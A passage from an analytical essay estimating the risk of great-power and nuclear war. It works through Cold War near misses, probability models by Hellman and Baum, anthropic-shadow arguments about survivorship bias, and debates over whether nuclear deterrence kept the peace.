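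James Lindsay wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity* (2026) that luck and personal courage sometimes matter as much as skillful diplomacy. Kennedy's decision not to retaliate that Saturday illustrates why luck and skill are hard to separate. It was a deliberate choice, and in that sense not luck, but it went against an agreed plan that another president might have followed.

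### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked such warnings, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. According to Russia Matters, he also considered that Soviet ground radars showed no sign of an attack.

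The most likely cause of the false alarm was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun had lined up when the alarm sounded. High clouds could then have reflected enough infrared light into the satellite's sensors to look like a missile's exhaust. The Soviet Union had rushed the system into service that year, and Petrov believed that the investigators tried to blame him for its faults.

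Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but several other things would probably have had to go wrong before the Soviet Union fired its missiles. The popular claim that he personally prevented a nuclear war assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched on a warning alone, which is probably wrong. Its forces were organized mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A confirmed warning would have led at most to a preliminary order that made a later launch possible, and the leadership would still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. At least three levels of command above Petrov would also have examined the alarm. Forden and colleagues were less sure in 2000, writing that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear.

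Six weeks later, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports, based on newly released documents, that Soviet forces loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft in Eastern Europe. American commanders would normally have responded with their own alert, but Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised against it.

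How close NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer came to causing a war is still in dispute. A 1990 review for the American president concluded that the United States may have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. But the relevant Politburo records do not mention the exercise, and several senior Soviet officials later denied knowing of any preparations to strike first. The released documents leave little doubt that Soviet forces went on alert, but they do not show that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Even if the leaders did not, forces on alert could have started a war through an accident or a misjudgment, and the Politburo's files would contain little evidence of that danger.

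### Crises multiplied by the chance of escalation

The usual way to turn such incidents into an estimate is to split the risk in two:

yearly rate of war = serious crises per year × chance that a crisis becomes a war

Although there has been no great-power war since 1945, history gives some idea of how often crises occur. Suppose there have been ten serious crises between great powers in those 81 years, or about one every eight years. The table shows how the result depends on the chance that each crisis becomes a war.

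| Chance that each crisis becomes a war | Chance of ten crises and no war | Yearly rate of war | Chance of war in the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.12% | 3% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 14% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.2% | 27% |
| 25% | 6% | 3.1% | 54% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.2% | 79% |

Ten crises without a war all but rule out even odds of war in each. They do not rule out a 10% chance in each, which would have made the chance of at least one war 65%. Someone who believes the 10% figure can reasonably say that the peace owed much to luck. But ten peaceful outcomes are 2.6 times as probable at a 1% chance per crisis as at 10%, and if the chance was 1%, luck had little to do with the peace.

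A longer list of near misses does not by itself mean a higher risk. With ten crises and no war, the 95% upper limit on the chance of war is about 26% per crisis, or 3.2% a year. Counting sixty incidents instead gives an upper limit of about 5% per incident, or 3.6% a year. Both annual limits are close to the 3.7% that follows from 81 years without a war, because each additional incident that ended peacefully is also evidence that such incidents usually do. Near misses add information only if we can judge how close each one came to war.

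### Hellman's estimates

Hellman said in 2008 that he had searched for any study estimating how often nuclear deterrence fails and had found none. He made his own estimate for one path to a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, a crisis like the one over Cuba. He multiplied four numbers:

- the rate of events that could set off such a crisis, 6% a year
- the chance that one of them does, 33%
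- the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, 10% to 50%
- the chance that this use leads to full-scale war, 10% to 50%

The product is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He called this a lower bound because it leaves out every other path, and noted that it was still 200 to 5,000 times the yearly risk of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear power plant.

The 6% annual rate comes from three events in the first fifty years of nuclear deterrence (Hellman 2012). Baum and colleagues identify them as the Cuban missile crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, which gives the 33% chance that an event becomes one. Baum and colleagues rightly object that these two figures should also have been given as ranges, since a slightly different history might have produced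 one event or five. Three events in fifty years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.2% to 17.5% a year, and one crisis out of three events is even weaker evidence for the 33%. The last two numbers are Hellman's judgment.

His later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, drops most of these steps and gives a higher figure, about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He rules out 10% a year as too high because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1% as too low because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years. Over that time one would expect fifteen crises as bad as the one in 1962, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

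The argument for the lower limit is weaker than it looks. With one major crisis every 66 years, each would need a 66% chance of causing nuclear war to produce a total risk of 1% a year, which is higher than Kennedy's most pessimistic estimate. Major crises alone could not produce a 3% annual risk, even if every one ended in war. Smaller crises and false alarms would have to account for much of the risk, and Hellman lists many but does not calculate their share. His range is a reasonable guess, but the single major crisis supports its lower end better than its middle.

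Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk of nuclear war to the world playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine and once a year after it. With one bullet in six chambers, that is a risk of about 1.1% a year before the invasion and 17% a year during the war. By the end of 2025 the war had lasted nearly four years, and the chance of surviving four turns is 48%. The absence of a nuclear war since the invasion is therefore almost no evidence against even this high estimate.

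These estimates are all for nuclear war. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would be a great-power war, but a great-power war could also stay conventional, so the rate of great-power war must be at least as high.

### Fourteen paths to nuclear war

Baum and colleagues extended the method to every path to nuclear war they could identify. They divide these wars into two kinds. In one, a state that knows it is not under nuclear attack decides to strike first. In the other, a state wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack and fires what it thinks is retaliation.

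yearly rate = (threats per year × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs of attack per year × chance that one leads to a launch)

A first strike can follow a crisis, a proxy war or a direct war, and the escalation can be deliberate or unintended, which makes six scenarios. Another eight, for a total of fourteen, involve a false belief. In four of them, the belief follows a nuclear explosion that was not an act of war but an accident at home, an accident abroad, an unauthorized use or a terrorist bomb. In the other four, it comes from a military exercise, a natural or civilian event that looks like an attack, human error or a technical fault.

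The researchers compiled 60 historical incidents, including the atomic bombing of Japan, to go with the scenarios. They declined to calculate a probability, judging that it would take considerable guesswork because experts disagree on how close each incident came to war. Scouras, in *Reflections*, compared case studies, expert surveys, risk models of this kind and complex systems theory, and reached a similar view that none of them is enough alone.

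The model still helps show why risks bunch together. When tension is high, threats and some kinds of false alarm become more frequent, and leaders are more likely to act on them. Suppose one year in ten is tense. Tense years bring five false alarms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, while calm years bring one, with a 1 in 100,000 chance. The risk averages about 0.05% a year, nearly all of it from the tense years. Multiplying the average number of alarms by the average chance of a launch gives about 0.015%, less than a third of the true figure. Hellman makes a similar point about the past, estimating that the worst month of 1962 accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years.

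### Did the safeguards work or nearly fail?

When an officer catches a false alarm, the incident can be read as evidence of luck or as evidence that the system worked. *"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) supports the second reading. It reviewed the alleged close calls since 1945 and concluded that none came very close and that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible and careful.

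Scott Sagan reads such incidents as evidence that the system is less safe than it looks. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* found many accidents and false alarms in American nuclear forces and argued that in complicated organizations the safeguards themselves can cause accidents. During the Cuban crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, which turned out to be a bear. This triggered an alarm system meant to protect against sabotage, but at an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, the one meaning that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft and had almost taken off when an official drove onto the runway to stop them.

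In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), Benoît Pelopidas argues that policymakers have long acknowledged nuclear luck while scholars have mostly left it out of their explanations. He stresses that control over nuclear weapons and knowledge about them are both limited. If a crisis ended well for reasons outside anyone's control, that is no evidence that the controls are sound. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* supports him with cases in which individuals prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais fairly replies that people are part of the system and commanders rely on their judgment. But if safety depended on who was on duty, it matters how many others in that position would have done the same.

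Hellman tries to estimate the odds in such incidents. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Since one of the two generals was willing to go ahead, Hellman puts the chance that the order would have been carried out at roughly 50%. For the Soviet submarine B-59 he suggests about 25%, if the reports are true. Two officers are a tiny sample. Hellman also chose both incidents because they were alarming, so his figures are probably too high for crises in general.

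A better guide to how close an incident came to war is the number of independent barriers that still stood in the way. Three barriers that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated. But some shared pressure might give each barrier an even chance of failing in one incident out of ten, while each fails about 5.6% of the time in the other nine. Each barrier would still fail one time in ten overall, but all three would fail together about one time in 80. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal the difference.

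By this standard, the 1983 false alarm was less dangerous than its reputation suggests. After Petrov there were several layers of command, a policy of waiting for explosions, and radars that sunlight on clouds could not affect. Fear might have weakened the human barriers together, because Soviet leaders were worried about a surprise attack that autumn. The B-59 incident looks worse because the men who could have stopped the captain were in the same submarine, under the same depth charges and possibly sharing the same mistaken belief that war had begun. A single torpedo would not necessarily have started a nuclear war, but little on board could have prevented its launch apart from the judgment of a few exhausted officers.

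Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* sets out both readings of the Cuban incidents and adds that a complex system can fail as a whole even when no single component is to blame. This makes it less reassuring that individual components have worked. Operators have caught many false alarms, but crises are short, so they must have caught most of them in calm periods. Their record is therefore weaker evidence of how they would handle a false alarm during a crisis like the one in October 1962.

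### Hidden incidents, shared causes and learning

The list of known incidents is incomplete. The public learned of Petrov's alarm in the early 1990s and of B-59's torpedo about forty years after the event. Andrew Bennett notes that secrecy makes the sample of known cases biased as well as incomplete. Baum and colleagues expect their list to cover the United States better than other countries, because the United States is relatively open and researchers have studied it more. Undiscovered incidents would matter most if they came closer to war than the known ones, and officials have strong reasons to hide an incident that nearly ended in disaster. It is also unclear whether survivors can trust even a complete list.

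The number of crises also depends on what counts as one. Baum and colleagues point out that the fighting in Ukraine before 2018 could be classed as a proxy war or a direct war for Russia, and as a crisis or a proxy war for the United States. Counting more crises lowers the plausible chance of escalation in each, which partly offsets the effect on the yearly rate. But the definition has a large effect on any estimate that applies the chance of escalation from one famous crisis to a long list of milder ones.

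Many crises also share the same alliances, weapons and habits of command, so an estimate that is wrong about the danger of one crisis is probably wrong in the same direction about the others. Suppose the chance of war is equally likely to be 2% in every crisis or 18% in every crisis. The average is 10%, but the chance of ten peaceful crises is 48%, compared with 35% if the chance of war were known to be 10% in every crisis. After those ten, the 2% view has an 86% probability, and the estimated chance of war in the next crisis falls to about 4%. So if the main doubt is about how dangerous crises are in general, the peaceful record is more reassuring than the table suggests.

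Governments also learn from close calls. After 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. After 1983 Soviet engineers rewrote the warning software, and from the next year a satellite in a different orbit provided a second view of the American missile fields, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. If the chance of war was 20% in the first of ten crises and fell by a fifth after each, the chance of getting through all ten was 39%, about the same as if the risk had been 10% in every crisis. But the chance of war in the next crisis would be about 2% instead of 10%. Records of what each side changed after a scare can help show whether the risk was falling or constant.

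People can also forget lessons or learn the wrong ones. Pelopidas's *The unbearable lightness of luck* describes overconfidence in the control of nuclear crises as a danger in itself, made worse by the death of the last senior witness to the Cuban crisis. A leader who believes that Kennedy and Khrushchev managed 1962 by skill may take more risks than one who knows about the submarine. Some fixes also address only the problem that prompted them. A second satellite removes one cause of false alarms, but it doesn't keep a pilot from getting lost or leaders from planning an invasion based on bad intelligence.

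## Whether our own survival biases the record

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by members selected because they survived. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet protects the heart, and finds ten people who follow it and have reached the age of 100. None has had a fatal heart attack, but this is almost no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked for centenarians and would probably have found ten even if the diet were harmful. If the researcher had chosen ten dieters in their youth and all had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) uses this example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* to question a popular argument about catastrophes. The argument is that people who look back on a dangerous past are like the centenarians, because anyone the danger had killed would not be there to look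 back. On that view, the long peace might look much the same to us however dangerous it was.

Starting the clock at the end of the last great-power war is an ordinary selection effect, but it does not bias the estimate if such wars begin at a constant rate. Although the number of wars since then is zero by definition, the length of the run is not fixed. At a constant rate, the chance that someone looking back from a random date finds 81 or more years since the last war is the same as the chance of going 81 years without one.

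Anyone asking about the risk of great-power war now has a reason to look at the years since 1945 whether or not they were peaceful, because they are the most recent. By contrast, searching five centuries for the quietest stretch and then treating its quiet as surprising would be a bias.

### The argument that survivors see too little danger

The more troubling kind of selection involves the observer. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* defines an observation selection effect as one that arises when a thing's properties affect, or are correlated with, whether anyone is there to observe it. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to disasters that could destroy the Earth, such as a black hole formed in a collision of cosmic rays. They argued that life's survival on Earth for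 nearly four billion years does not show that such disasters are extremely rare, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have not been destroyed. A typical region of space might be sterilized every 10,000 years, they wrote, and the Earth might have been extremely lucky.

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that our own survival would not bias, and chose the date the Earth formed. If sterilizing disasters were common, nearly all civilizations would arise on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their part of space. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that most of the disasters they discuss would destroy only planets that already exist. A planet's chance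 of surviving its first few billion years would then be the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's date would not show how common these disasters are.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to disasters that might kill everyone but sometimes don't, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe, because they would have left no observers. In the paper's main example, a disaster has a 50% chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. The true probability is then calculated to be 5.5 times the one estimated from the survivors' records. Thomas quotes the paper as saying that, for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". If that is right, decades without an all-out nuclear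 war are no evidence of how likely one was, at least if such a war would have left nobody alive.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, measured how large the bias could be for natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so if the risk of natural extinction has been constant, it is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year and probably below one in 87,000. But if a species needs a long time to develop the science to study its own past, any scientist will find a long history of survival, even if the risk was high.

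The researchers found that this bias matters less than it seems. Suppose that a species becomes capable of science through a lucky step that could happen in any year. If the risk of extinction were as high as one in 1,000 a year, the few species that managed the step would mostly have done so early, and would typically look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low risk, and allowing for selection raised the upper limits on that risk by less than a factor of two. The history becomes uninformative only if science cannot arrive until nearly 200,000 years have passed, which the researchers thought implausible. Anyone who believes this and also puts the extinction risk at one in 10,000 a year has to accept that humanity survived against odds of more than 200 million to one, and that science was even less likely than that to arrive early.

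Tegmark and Bostrom said that their limit does not apply to man-made disasters such as nuclear annihilation, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues said the same of theirs, because our ancestors did not face those risks.

### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Thomas's version of the example has one person in each generation. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with probability p, and humanity survives an eruption with probability q. If p is 50% and q is 10%, each generation has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive and a 45% chance of one that kills everyone.

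A person who is alive afterward knows that the 45% outcome did not happen. That leaves 55%, of which survivable eruptions make up 5 points:

pq / (1 − p + pq) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

So in the histories that contain survivors, eruptions occur in about one generation in 11, although the true chance was one in two, about 5.5 times as high.

This calculation correctly shows what survivors will probably find given a known risk. But people who estimate risks don't know the risk and have to infer it from what they have found.

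### Why the two effects cancel

Suppose someone in the eleventh generation finds exactly one eruption in the geological record. The table compares a world where eruptions happen in half of all generations with one where they happen in one out of 11. In both worlds, an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone.

| | Eruption chance 1 in 2 | Eruption chance 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
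| If it does, chance of exactly one eruption in the record | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as common in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so that row alone would suggest that the record understates the danger. But survival is about 280 times as likely in the safe world, so the combined evidence favors the safe world by about 72 to 1.

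Thomas's central point is that this is exactly the answer that somebody would get by ignoring extinction altogether. If a coin lands heads once in 11 tosses, the odds are also 72 to 1 in favor of a chance of 1 in 11 over a chance of 1 in 2. To see why, take any record of k eruptions in n generations. Its probability, including the fact that people survived every eruption, is

(number of ways to arrange k eruptions in n generations) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

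The last factor is the chance of surviving all k eruptions. It contains q and k but not p, so it is the same for every possible eruption rate and drops out of any comparison between them. Once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin while his dog watches and sometimes barks at heads. If the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

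The formula also covers disasters that nobody could survive. If q is zero, the record can only show zero events, and its probability is (1 − p)^n, the chance of n periods without a disaster. That chance is larger when p is smaller, so a run without a disaster is evidence for a low rate even though no living person could have seen anything else. The run still leaves some chance that the rate is well above zero, as any finite run without an event does.

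According to Thomas, people who argue for an anthropic shadow neglect a base rate. They treat survival as background and consider only the other evidence, when survival was the strongest evidence available. He finds the same mistake in the work of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose models take it as given that humans became capable of science. When he counts that fact as evidence, their correction disappears and the simple estimate returns. For Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, he finds that the 13.7 billion years the universe around us has lasted limit the rate of disasters to at most one per 4.5 billion years, at 95% confidence. This is stricter than the limit of one per 2.5 billion years that they got from the date the Earth formed. Thomas's limit follows from the rule of three, with 13.7 billion years in place of 81.

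People find this counterintuitive because it seems odd to learn from an observation that could not have gone otherwise. Thomas replies with the example of a woman whose fishing net has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish and learns nothing about the small ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the six-inch holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, but in the second she still learns something about them. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) draws a similar distinction about life in the universe. Selection explains why nobody observes a lifeless world, but not why a world with life exists.

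### An observer on Mars

Thomas tests his conclusion by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no risk of extinction. Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out humanity, but Jack, her contemporary on Earth, could not have. If the anthropic shadow were real, Jack should correct the geological record for it, while Jill should take the record at face value.

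But suppose they have shared everything they know. Both know how many eruptions there have been, how deadly eruptions are, and that Jack is alive on Earth and Jill on Mars. The only thing left for each to learn is which of the two they are. There is exactly one Jack and one Jill whatever the eruption rate, so learning that one is Jack rather than Jill is no evidence about eruptions, and Jack can trust the record if Jill can.

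Whether Jill can trust it depends on an assumption about chance that seems obvious. Thomas assumes that people who know who they are should give an event its ordinary probability, so that someone who knows a coin has a 30% chance of heads should be 30% confident of heads. This can conflict with the equally natural idea that people who do not yet know who they are should do the same. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a world contains ten people or a hundred, and Jacob exists either way. Someone who knows only that they are one of these people gives each world 50%, then learns that they are Jacob. They had a one in ten chance of being Jacob in the small world and a one in a hundred chance in the large one, so their confidence in the small world rises to 91%. They can give the coin its ordinary probability before they learn their identity or after, but not both, unless they also count their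 own existence as evidence for the larger world.

Thomas gives priority to the person who knows who they are. He argues that otherwise, everyday reasoning about coins would depend on how many people a toss might eventually bring into existence. He accepts that other philosophers dispute this, but rejecting the assumption would not bring back the anthropic shadow in its original form. Jack and Jill would both become more pessimistic, because both would favor worlds with fewer people, and Jill's pessimism could not come from any catastrophe hidden from her.

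### Views on which the number of observers matters

Philosophers who think that the number of observers matters usually start from one of two principles. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your world. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. The two principles lead to different conclusions about many puzzles, including the doomsday argument. If humanity will number either a billion people in total or a trillion, being among the first billion is a thousand times as likely in the small case, so the self-sampling assumption makes early extinction look much more probable. The self-indication assumption cancels this effect by favoring the larger world by the same factor before you consider your place in the birth order.

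*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through the Cold War under both the self-sampling assumption and the self-indication assumption. In its example, a cold war causes extinction 99% of the time in a dangerous world and 10% of the time in a safer one, and the two kinds of world are equally likely. Half of the people in a world without extinction live before the cold war and half after it. The initial probability of a dangerous world is 50% under the self-sampling assumption and 43.6% under the self-indication assumption, because dangerous worlds tend to have fewer people in them. Someone living after a cold war should put that probability at 1.1% under either assumption. The two agree because the example is simplified so that every surviving world has the same number of people. If dangerous worlds also had shorter futures, the self-sampling assumption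 would make the danger look greater, but because of the doomsday argument and not because of anything missing from the past.

The anthropic shadow can be defended only with two further assumptions. The first is that there are so many inhabited planets that some will survive whatever the risk. The second is that you can be regarded as a random member of the observers who have reached the same stage of history as you. Such observers are then certain to exist, so survival is no longer evidence. For the eleventh generation and its single eruption, this leaves only the middle row of the table, which gives odds of about 4 to 1 in favor of the *dangerous* world. But if you count yourself among everyone in the first 11 generations, the odds are about 13 to 1 in favor of the safe one. Neither geology nor history can settle which group is right, and it is hard even to define "the same stage of history"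 for another planet. I would not base an estimate on a choice that can reverse the answer, and I see little reason to let a narrow choice of group override the 72 to 1 that ordinary probability gives.

The general question remains open. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) proposes that people should take into account both that they exist and that some process selected them from a pool of potential observers whose data nobody analyzed. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that observers are not special, because the same uncertainty about selection arises with any set of things and calls for the usual statistical methods. On that view, the anthropic shadow is like the case of the centenarians, where what we can infer depends on how the sample was selected.

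Online debates about the shadow have repeatedly used Russian roulette as a more practical test. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives, and must now play again with either gun. The player should keep the same gun. At the outset, a player who plans to keep it has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 0.1% chance. Someone betting on the players from outside would also favor the one who keeps the gun. If survival were no evidence about which gun the player had picked, there would be no reason to prefer either.

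### A great-power war would leave observers

For most great-power wars, we don't need to settle any of this, because people would survive to record them. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. If the United States and the Soviet Union had fought a conventional war in 1961, people alive in 2026 would know about it. The record could easily have included such a war, so its absence is an ordinary observation.

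Even the version of the argument most favorable to the anthropic shadow makes almost no difference here. Suppose there are many worlds like ours and you regard yourself as a random person alive in one of them in 2026. War then biases the record only by reducing the number of people who can look back on it. The table again compares annual rates of 2% and 0.5%, starting from even odds, and shows how the evidence from 81 years without a great-power war weakens as the imagined wars become deadlier.

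| Population in 2026 after such a war, as a share of what it would have been | How strongly 81 quiet years favor the lower rate | Probability of the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 50% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 10% | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 1% | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 0% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

On Thomas's view, the answer is 77% in every row. On the opposing view, the evidence keeps almost all its force for a war like the two world wars, loses some for a war that halves the population, and loses all of it only if the war leaves almost nobody alive. So the dispute about the anthropic shadow affects estimates of the risk of human extinction far more than estimates of the risk of great-power war.

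A nuclear war between great powers lies somewhere in the middle of the table, depending on how many people the war and any collapse in harvests would kill. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction. Combined with Kennedy's lowest estimate of the risk of war in 1962, one in three, that gives a chance of extinction that year of about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risks. But on the same assumption, 999 nuclear wars in 1,000 would leave survivors to record them.

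The quiet years since 1945 are evidence about the risk of great-power war, even for people whose own births depended on them. Someone in Washington or Moscow might object that a nuclear war would have killed nearly everyone there, so a person in those cities should expect to find a peaceful past. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any large change in history, since such changes alter who meets whom and which children are born. Many people born in 1950 exist only because the Second World War brought their parents together, so they could never have observed a world without that war. Yet nobody thinks this stops them from learning from it how often such wars happen.

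### What selection does to a count of near misses

Lists of near misses do suffer from ordinary survivorship bias. They leave out crises that led to war, so anyone who estimated the danger from such a list alone would conclude that crises never lead to war. The estimate should also count the crises that did. If there have been ten near misses between great powers since 1945, and the Korean War counts as a crisis that became a great-power war, then one crisis in 11, or 9%, became such a war.

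The anthropic version of the problem would be much worse if it were sound. If every crisis either ended peacefully or killed everyone, the full-strength shadow argument would let survivors judge a hypothesis only by how well it predicts what survivors see. Survivors would typically see ten peaceful crises in 81 years if crises were fairly rare and harmless, but also if a crisis happened in 58% of years and nine out of ten were fatal. In the second case, though, the chance of anyone surviving all 81 years is less than one in a trillion trillion. Thomas's argument allows us to reject the second hypothesis for that reason, so the estimates from ten peaceful crises need no correction for our survival.

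Real crises also have many possible endings between peace and extinction. Suppose that ten crises each had a 25% chance of nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten without one would be 5.6%. If one such war in ten killed everyone, there would be a 78% chance that someone survived all ten crises, and 7.3% of the histories with survivors would contain no nuclear war. Our survival would therefore make the peaceful record only slightly less surprising. It could explain the peace only if nearly every such war killed everyone.

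If there had been many very close calls, there should be many histories with a limited nuclear war, and their inhabitants should together outnumber people like us. Participants in *Nuclear war anthropics*, a forum discussion, used this argument against the idea that we are lucky survivors of many close calls. One participant countered that a world without a nuclear war holds far more people than any single ruined one. This is true, but the peaceful worlds hold most of the people only if the war would be very deadly or very unlikely. An exchange of a few warheads would leave billions alive, as would a single nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer in 1962. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and selection cannot explain the absence of such limited attacks. The lack of a nuclear war is therefore evidence of a lower risk, though *Datasets that change the odds you exist*,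 a forum post, argues that 62 years without one should lower a sensible estimate only a little.

Whatever selection explains about the past, it will not protect us in the future, though some people conclude that it will. When *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied the anthropic shadow to relations between states, a commenter objected that belief in such protection was "literal magic" under a new name. If a gun has a bullet in one of its six chambers and someone spins the cylinder before each shot, a player who has survived ten shots still has a one in six chance of dying on the eleventh.

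## What kept the peace and whether it will last

Past years without a great-power war do not prevent one, so such wars will stay rare only as long as whatever has made them rare lasts. Suppose some cause holds the chance of war at 0.5% a year, and without it the chance would be 2%. If the cause is sure to last, the chance of a great-power war in the next 25 years is 12%. If there is a 3% chance each year that the cause ends for good, the chance of war is 20%. The record since 1945 is a poor guide to how likely the cause is to end, because it can end long before a war breaks out. If the cause in this example had ended 20 years ago, there would still have been a 67% chance of no war since.

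A forecast therefore has to consider what caused the peace and whether those causes still operate. The usual candidates are nuclear deterrence, changed attitudes to war, trade, norms against conquest, and American-led alliances.

### Nuclear deterrence

John Lewis Gaddis gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons and to the satellites that let each superpower watch the other's forces, according to an essay on E-International Relations. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, pointed to two changes after 1945, the arrival of nuclear weapons and the shift from several great powers to two. He argued that when there are only two, each knows who threatens it and relies mainly on its own strength, so miscalculation is less likely. But the two-power world ended with the Soviet Union in 1991, and the peace has lasted another 35 years. The explanation now depends more on nuclear weapons,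 which Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear myths and political realities*, called "a tremendous force for peace".

Waltz distinguished deterrence from defense. A state defends itself by trying to make an attack fail, but it can deter an attack it may be unable to stop if it can punish the attacker by more than the attacker could gain. He contrasted the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into because they expected an easy victory, with the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious because they could lose everything.

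This kind of deterrence requires second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends less on how many weapons a state has than on how many would survive. A country with 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find has this capability, while one with 2,000 warheads at a few exposed bases may not. If neither side's weapons could survive a surprise attack, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, if only from fear that the other was about to. Survivable weapons on both sides remove that reason, because neither would gain anything by striking first and both could wait.

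No two great powers that both had nuclear weapons have fought a war against each other. The Soviet Union and China clashed on their border in 1969, but the fighting was very small in scale, and China had no nuclear weapons when it fought the United States in Korea. This record is the best evidence for deterrence, but great powers without nuclear weapons have also avoided war with other great powers since 1953, so the record doesn't show how much of the peace is due to deterrence.

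Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons were not needed to keep the peace. Crediting them with it assumes that there would otherwise have been a war, and he saw little reason to expect one. The United States and the Soviet Union were the big winners of 1945 and had no grievance worth another world war. Both remembered the last one, which had killed some 50 million people, and both believed that a small conflict could grow into something similar. Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Stalin also knew what American industry could do, because it had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks and more than half a pound of food per soldier for every day of the war. Mueller compared adding nuclear weapons to raising a jump from the fifth floor to the fiftieth, since the lower height would already deter almost anyone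 who enjoys life.

Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, agreed that the superpowers were mostly satisfied but thought nuclear weapons still made a difference. Most people in the defeated countries survived the Second World War, and many later prospered. A leader planning a conventional war can hope for a quick win, like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967, and can seek terms if the war goes badly. A nuclear war could destroy both sides within hours, leaving no time to reconsider. Jervis thought this made leaders wary of crises as well as wars. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," when he heard that a U-2 had strayed over the Soviet Union.

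Mueller's argument is about how the Cold War would have gone without nuclear weapons, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* calls it a counterfactual that cannot be proven one way or the other. But Jervis's explanation has an advantage for forecasting. Mueller's reasons depend mostly on who the great powers were in 1945 and what they had just lived through, while fear of nuclear destruction should also restrain a dissatisfied power, or one with no memory of a world war.

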